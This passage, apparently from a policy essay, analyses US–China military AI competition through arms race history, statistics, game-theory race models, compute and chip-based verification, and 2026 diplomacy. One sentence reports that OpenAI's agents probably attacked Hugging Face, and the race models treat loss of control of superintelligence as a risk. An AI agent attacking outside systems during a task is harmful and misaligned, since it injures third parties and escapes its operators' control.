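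Most of this hedging has causes other than AI. European governments were already rearming because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Trump gave them further reason to doubt him in January 2026, when he threatened eight European countries with tariffs over his attempt to acquire Greenland. There is no good evidence that the American AI buildup would have made them hedge if relations had otherwise been good. Europe's independence is also limited, since Mistral trains its models largely on American chips.

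Hedging by allies can sometimes help the leader. Washington has asked Europeans for years to spend more on defence, and a Europe that can produce its own drones leaves more American weapons for Asia. But Washington has less influence over a country that has its own software and so needs American permission less often. Separate systems also may not work well together in a war. The most dangerous form of hedging would be for an ally to build nuclear weapons. In recent polls, about 70 percent or more of South Koreans have supported doing so, though support was already high before military AI became a major issue.

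The United States could reassure its allies by giving them copies of its models to run on their own computers, as the Pentagon ran Claude on its own. Washington could not then switch the models off during a quarrel, so allies would fear abandonment less. But each copy would be another target for Chinese spies, and Washington could not stop an ally from using its copy to start a war.

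## Whether rivals would build anyway and whether restraint could be checked

Allies and suppliers affect how well a buildup works, but whether a state needs one at all depends mostly on why its rivals are building and whether each side could check that the other had stopped.

### Fear and ambition

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis set out two explanations of why rivals arm. In the spiral model, the security dilemma drives two frightened states to arm although neither wants a war. In the deterrence model, one side wants to change the existing order and attacks when it sees weakness. The models imply opposite policies, because reassurance calms a frightened rival but encourages an aggressive one, while a buildup alarms the first and deters the second. People who fear spirals usually cite 1914, while those who fear weakness cite 1938, when Britain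 and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and he occupied Prague within six months.

A rival's buildup alone can't show which model applies, because frightened and aggressive states both arm. Timing is better evidence, because a frightened state tends to speed up or slow down its buildup in response to its rival, while an aggressive one keeps to its own schedule. The kind of weapon matters too, since landing ships are more useful for taking an island than for defending a coast. Secrecy is poor evidence, because a weak state may hide its forces to conceal how weak they are.

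The best test of whether a rival would build anyway is how it responds to a concession that requires a real sacrifice. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops. Western governments began to take his promises more seriously, since a leader planning an invasion would probably have kept those troops.

A state can also be both frightened and ambitious. China fears American military technology and wants control of Taiwan. American restraint in AI might ease that fear, but China would still want control of Taiwan.

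### What is known of China's aims

China's leaders have said openly that they want AI throughout their armed forces. The 2019 defence white paper describes a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese military's term for warfare built around AI. In 2017, Xi Jinping set targets of completing the military's modernisation by 2035 and making it world-class by the middle of the century. Both statements predate the current American buildup, which suggests that China would develop a good deal of military AI whatever Washington did.

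But Chinese planners were also reacting to the United States. Elsa Kania found that they closely followed the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort begun in 2014 to preserve the American lead, partly through autonomous systems. The timing therefore supports both models. American restraint would probably not have prevented a Chinese programme, though it might have made it smaller or slower.

Observers disagree about how much China's military would let machines decide. At the UN in 2018, China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, cannot be switched off once started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little. Critics see the proposal as a way to embarrass the United States while China builds freely, but it could also be a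 cautious opening offer.

American officials have said that Xi told his forces to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. Such an order would not mean he has decided to invade, and outsiders don't know what would lead him to do so. They know even less about whether he wants AI that could dominate the United States.

### Arming against an imagined rival

In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union had far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* recounts how wrong they were about this "missile gap". A secret 1961 intelligence estimate, which the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg later described, put the number of Soviet missiles at four, all at one site. The United States had about forty. The US Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined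 their objections.

Nikita Khrushchev contributed to the error by claiming that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Missy Cummings, an AI expert quoted in the Bulletin, thinks progress in AI is even easier to fake, so one country's bluff could lead others to spend heavily on abilities that nobody has.

The fear of a German bomb that started the Manhattan Project was mistaken too. In June 1942, Germany's leaders decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, because it would take too long to affect the war. American scientists did not know this, and the Bulletin accepts that they were right to begin. But by late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, which shows that a race can continue after the reason for it has gone.

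Governments also underestimate their rivals' progress. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union did so the next month.

The political scientist Charles Glaser calls a buildup "suboptimal" when it is "poorly matched to its security environment". Germany's battleship programme before 1914 is a good example. Britain built more battleships in response and drew closer to France and Russia, so Germany spent heavily and ended up with more enemies. In Glaser's account, a state that faces a real threat may be right to race even if the race is dangerous. If war follows, that doesn't prove the buildup was a mistake, because the threat may have caused both the buildup and the war.

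### Arms races and war in the statistics

Michael Wallace published the best-known figures in 1979, after examining 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. His definition of an arms race requires abnormally fast growth in spending.

| | Disputes | Became wars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an arms race | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Without an arms race | 71 | 3 | 4% |

The difference is very large, but Wallace counted each pair of countries in a large war separately, so many of his cases came from the two world wars. In 1983, the political scientist Paul Diehl counted each war once and used a different measure of buildups. A quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars, and ten of the thirteen wars in his data began without a mutual buildup.

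Both men started from disputes, so they left out any buildup that prevented one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison corrected for this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by studying pairs of states that regarded each other as rivals at some time from 1816 to 1993, whether or not they had a dispute. A pair counted as racing if both states increased military spending or personnel by at least 8 percent a year for three years in a row. Racing pairs were more likely to have armed disputes and to go to war. This is the best statistical evidence against the view that arms races usually keep the peace.

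Other work limits how far the result applies. Susan Sample found that mutual buildups made disputes more likely to become wars before 1945 but not afterwards, perhaps because nuclear weapons made leaders more careful. In 2011, Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found the link mainly in long-established rivalries. The rivalry between the United States and China is fairly old, which suggests the link applies to them, but both countries have nuclear weapons, which suggests it may not.

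Researchers in these studies cannot assign countries to arms races at random, and states often arm because they already expect a war. Rivals who dispute territory are more likely to race, and they would be more likely to fight even without a race. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals dispute territory and 100 do not. Each pair in the first group has a 30 percent chance of war and each pair in the second has a 5 percent chance, whether or not they race. If 80 pairs in the first group and 20 in the second race, we would expect 25 wars among the 100 racing pairs and 10 among the other 100. Racing pairs would fight two and a half times as often, even though racing had no effect.

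Researchers can adjust for territorial disputes, but not for everything that leaders privately expect. They also count military spending and troops, which are poor measures of software. The statistics are a reason to doubt that a race between the United States and China would make war less likely, but they can't show how much AI would add to the existing danger of war over Taiwan.

### The number that changes the game

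Whether a state should build can depend on a single payoff. In this table, higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 for each | A: 0, B: 4 |
| **A builds** | A: 4, B: 0 | 1 for each |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A should therefore build in either case, and so should B. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

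If the 4 becomes a 2 and everything else stays the same, A does better by holding back when B holds back, but should still build if B builds. The game is now a trust dilemma. A credible promise could be enough for both sides to hold back, whereas a promise was worthless in the first game because each side gained by breaking it.

If building alone carried a 20 percent risk of a disaster worth −6, its value would fall from 4 to 2, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2. Any risk above 10 percent would bring it below 3. The same disaster would make the other outcomes worse too, but the game stays a trust dilemma as long as building is still the better reply to a rival that builds. Inspections can also lower the value of building alone, as the chance of detection did in Drexler's game.

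Small attack drones carry little risk of a disaster that large, so a race in drones is closer to the first game. Superintelligence may belong in the second, but only if governments believe it is dangerous.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how safety is affected when several teams race to build powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance of one. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. If another team wins without a disaster, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.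 At full enmity, *e* is 1 and losing is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ* / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's skill is public, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows, and chooses its lead divided by *e*. With *μ* set to 1, these formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

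| Race | Nobody's skill is known | Everybody's skill is known |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger, and so, more surprisingly, does more information about rivals' progress. A leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while a team without that information has less reason to take that risk. This casts doubt on Sarah Kreps's hope that openness about progress will calm a race. Inspectors would do better to reveal whether a rival is keeping an agreement than how close it is to winning.

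The percentages themselves mean little, because nobody knows the real values of *μ* and *e*. The model also leaves out the possibility that a disaster would be worse than total defeat, which is one of the main reasons critics give for not racing.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility in a model where two states each choose to race to superintelligence or pause. Racing increases a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. Loss of control harms both states by *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, so if *C* is 3, the disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

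Two other numbers affect the result. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does just as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Technological uncertainty determines how far a small advantage in capability or speed improves a state's chance of winning. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Mutual pause can last if *C* is at least | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if *C* is at least |
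|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. In the other rows, uncertainty about who would win, or a smaller prize, makes pausing attractive even when a disaster would do less harm.

In the model, a mutual pause is harder to reach when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both pause, and the other values are those in the first row. If *C* is 2, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. But the trailing state should race, because racing is its best chance of catching up. It would join the pause only if *C* were about 3.7 or more. If the United States is ahead, China would therefore be harder to persuade to pause.

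In this model, a state that pauses can still win, and its system is then perfectly safe, so "pause" means something closer to very careful development than to a ban. The case for pausing is weaker if a pause makes the technology only somewhat safer. The 15 percent risk is a rough figure based on surveys of researchers. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, the 1.6 in the first row would rise to 2.9.

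Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters, polls, new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers share safety test results with the government. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so the trend is less clear than they suggest. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

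### What inspectors could count

Arms inspectors do best with things they can measure. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted.

Computing power is the easiest part of AI to measure. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, the speculative figure for Grok 4, would occupy about 160,000 chips for three months if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. The chips and their cooling would use more than 200 megawatts. Satellites can photograph a site that size during construction, and inspectors could check its electricity use and count its chips.

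Smaller runs are much harder to find. Training the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 took about one eighty-sixth as many calculations, so at the same speed it would have occupied fewer than 2,000 chips and used less than 3 megawatts. A run that size could go unnoticed among the other work in an ordinary commercial data centre. A limit on large runs would therefore have to fall as methods improved, and each reduction would bring more sites under inspection.

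China's chip industry makes counting chips even harder. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China is ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tries to build its own. An inspector would learn little about chips made in China from American sales records. Smuggled chips also end up in places that no record lists. In November 2026, the US government was investigating a chip executive for possible smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

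Software in weapons is almost impossible to check from outside. Two drones may look identical even though only one waits for a person's approval before it fires, and the owner can change this with an update after the inspectors have left. Letting inspectors read the code would show a rival how to defeat the drone. Researchers are learning to work out what a neural network does by studying its internals, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

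States could start with smaller steps, such as exchanging information about military AI research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* favours such confidence-building measures and suggests that it may be too early for formal limits. Nuclear arms control, the model for such limits, has also weakened. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

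### Guarantees built into chips

Inspectors might not have to watch every data centre if the AI chips inside could record and prove how they were used. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how governments could use such chips. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small second processor that recorded what the chip did. This processor could prove to an outsider that, for example, the chip took no part in a forbidden training run, without the owner having to hand over the model. It could also block work that broke agreed rules, and it would disable the device if anyone tried to open the enclosure.

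Neither China nor the United States would trust such a device if the other alone designed it. This worry has a precedent, since many people suspect the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening encryption standards. One answer is to put two processors in each device, one from each side, and lock the device if their results disagree. Another is to have each side build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since it would then want them to be as strong as possible.

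Aarne and Petrie describe several ways the system could fail. Someone could tamper with the devices in the factory or afterwards. A state could secretly make chips without the second processor, or build a large data centre from older chips that never had one. They propose supervising factories, registering chips and taking apart about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, taking devices apart at that rate would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. The chance would be almost 100 percent for 10,000 chips but only 1 percent for ten.

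The check would therefore be good at catching a secret training run that needed many thousands of altered chips, but poor at preventing theft, because a single altered device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. The scheme would cover only the most powerful chips, not the smaller ones in most drones. It is still a proposal, and millions of AI chips without such guarantees are already in use.

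### The American–Chinese dialogue

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while China calls them the AI Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised a meeting by November.

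In November, Bessent said the work had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). (Sputnik is a Russian state news agency.)

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the warning channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Even then, warnings could come late, because a government can't warn its rival about an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The channel would still be useful after a break-in, when the rival needs to know whether it was deliberate.

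On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi did not mention military operations in the passage Rediff quotes.

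Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the understanding. Even full compliance might change little. People approved the target at Minab, and people ordered the operation against the Chinese ship, so neither episode would have broken the rule as Bessent described it. Xi and President Biden had already reached a narrower but clearer agreement in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

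The talks have not slowed the competition. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks China has little reason to accept limits now because it is close enough behind to believe that it can catch up.

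### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, countries have held UN talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026.

On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, countries agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Whether any rules will be binding is still open.

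About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). A single country can block a decision under the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows broader support in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. But General Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding.

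Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997. Most countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less respectable and harder to buy, but it would not restrain the largest producers. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, suggests that countries unwilling to sign a treaty begin with voluntary safeguards, alone or in pairs. Countries can agree on these more readily than on a treaty because they are easier to abandon.

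### The case that rivals would cheat

Sceptics of an agreement can cite many broken promises besides the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force, but from the mid-1920s Germany secretly trained military pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, far from the inspectors in Germany. A state could similarly hide forbidden AI work by running it on computers in a friendly country.

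The risk of getting caught also differs between countries. Congress, journalists or employees could expose an American programme that broke an agreement. A Chinese programme would face much less scrutiny at home. The United States might therefore keep an agreement that China was breaking, even if both governments were equally tempted to cheat.

In a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that inspections deter cheating only if potential violators expect a response that hurts. Governments may prefer to ignore ambiguous evidence, since acting on it would mean ending a popular treaty and paying for new weapons. Evidence about AI would often be ambiguous, because a large data centre can train a forbidden model one month and run a shopping site the next.

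Supporters of an agreement reply that an imperfect treaty can still be worth having. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. The United States later accused Russia of secretly building a missile that the treaty banned, and withdrew in 2019. By then, the treaty had kept such missiles out of Europe for most of three decades.

The danger of cheating depends on how quickly it gives the cheater an advantage. A few hidden missiles would not have let Russia disarm the United States, which would have had years to respond. If a hidden AI project could produce a decisive advantage within months, the other state might find out too late, so inspections would have to catch the project before it finished. Rules about visible behaviour, such as those Scharre suggests for autonomous ships that meet at sea, are much easier to enforce, because a captain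 could see a violation on radar as it happened.
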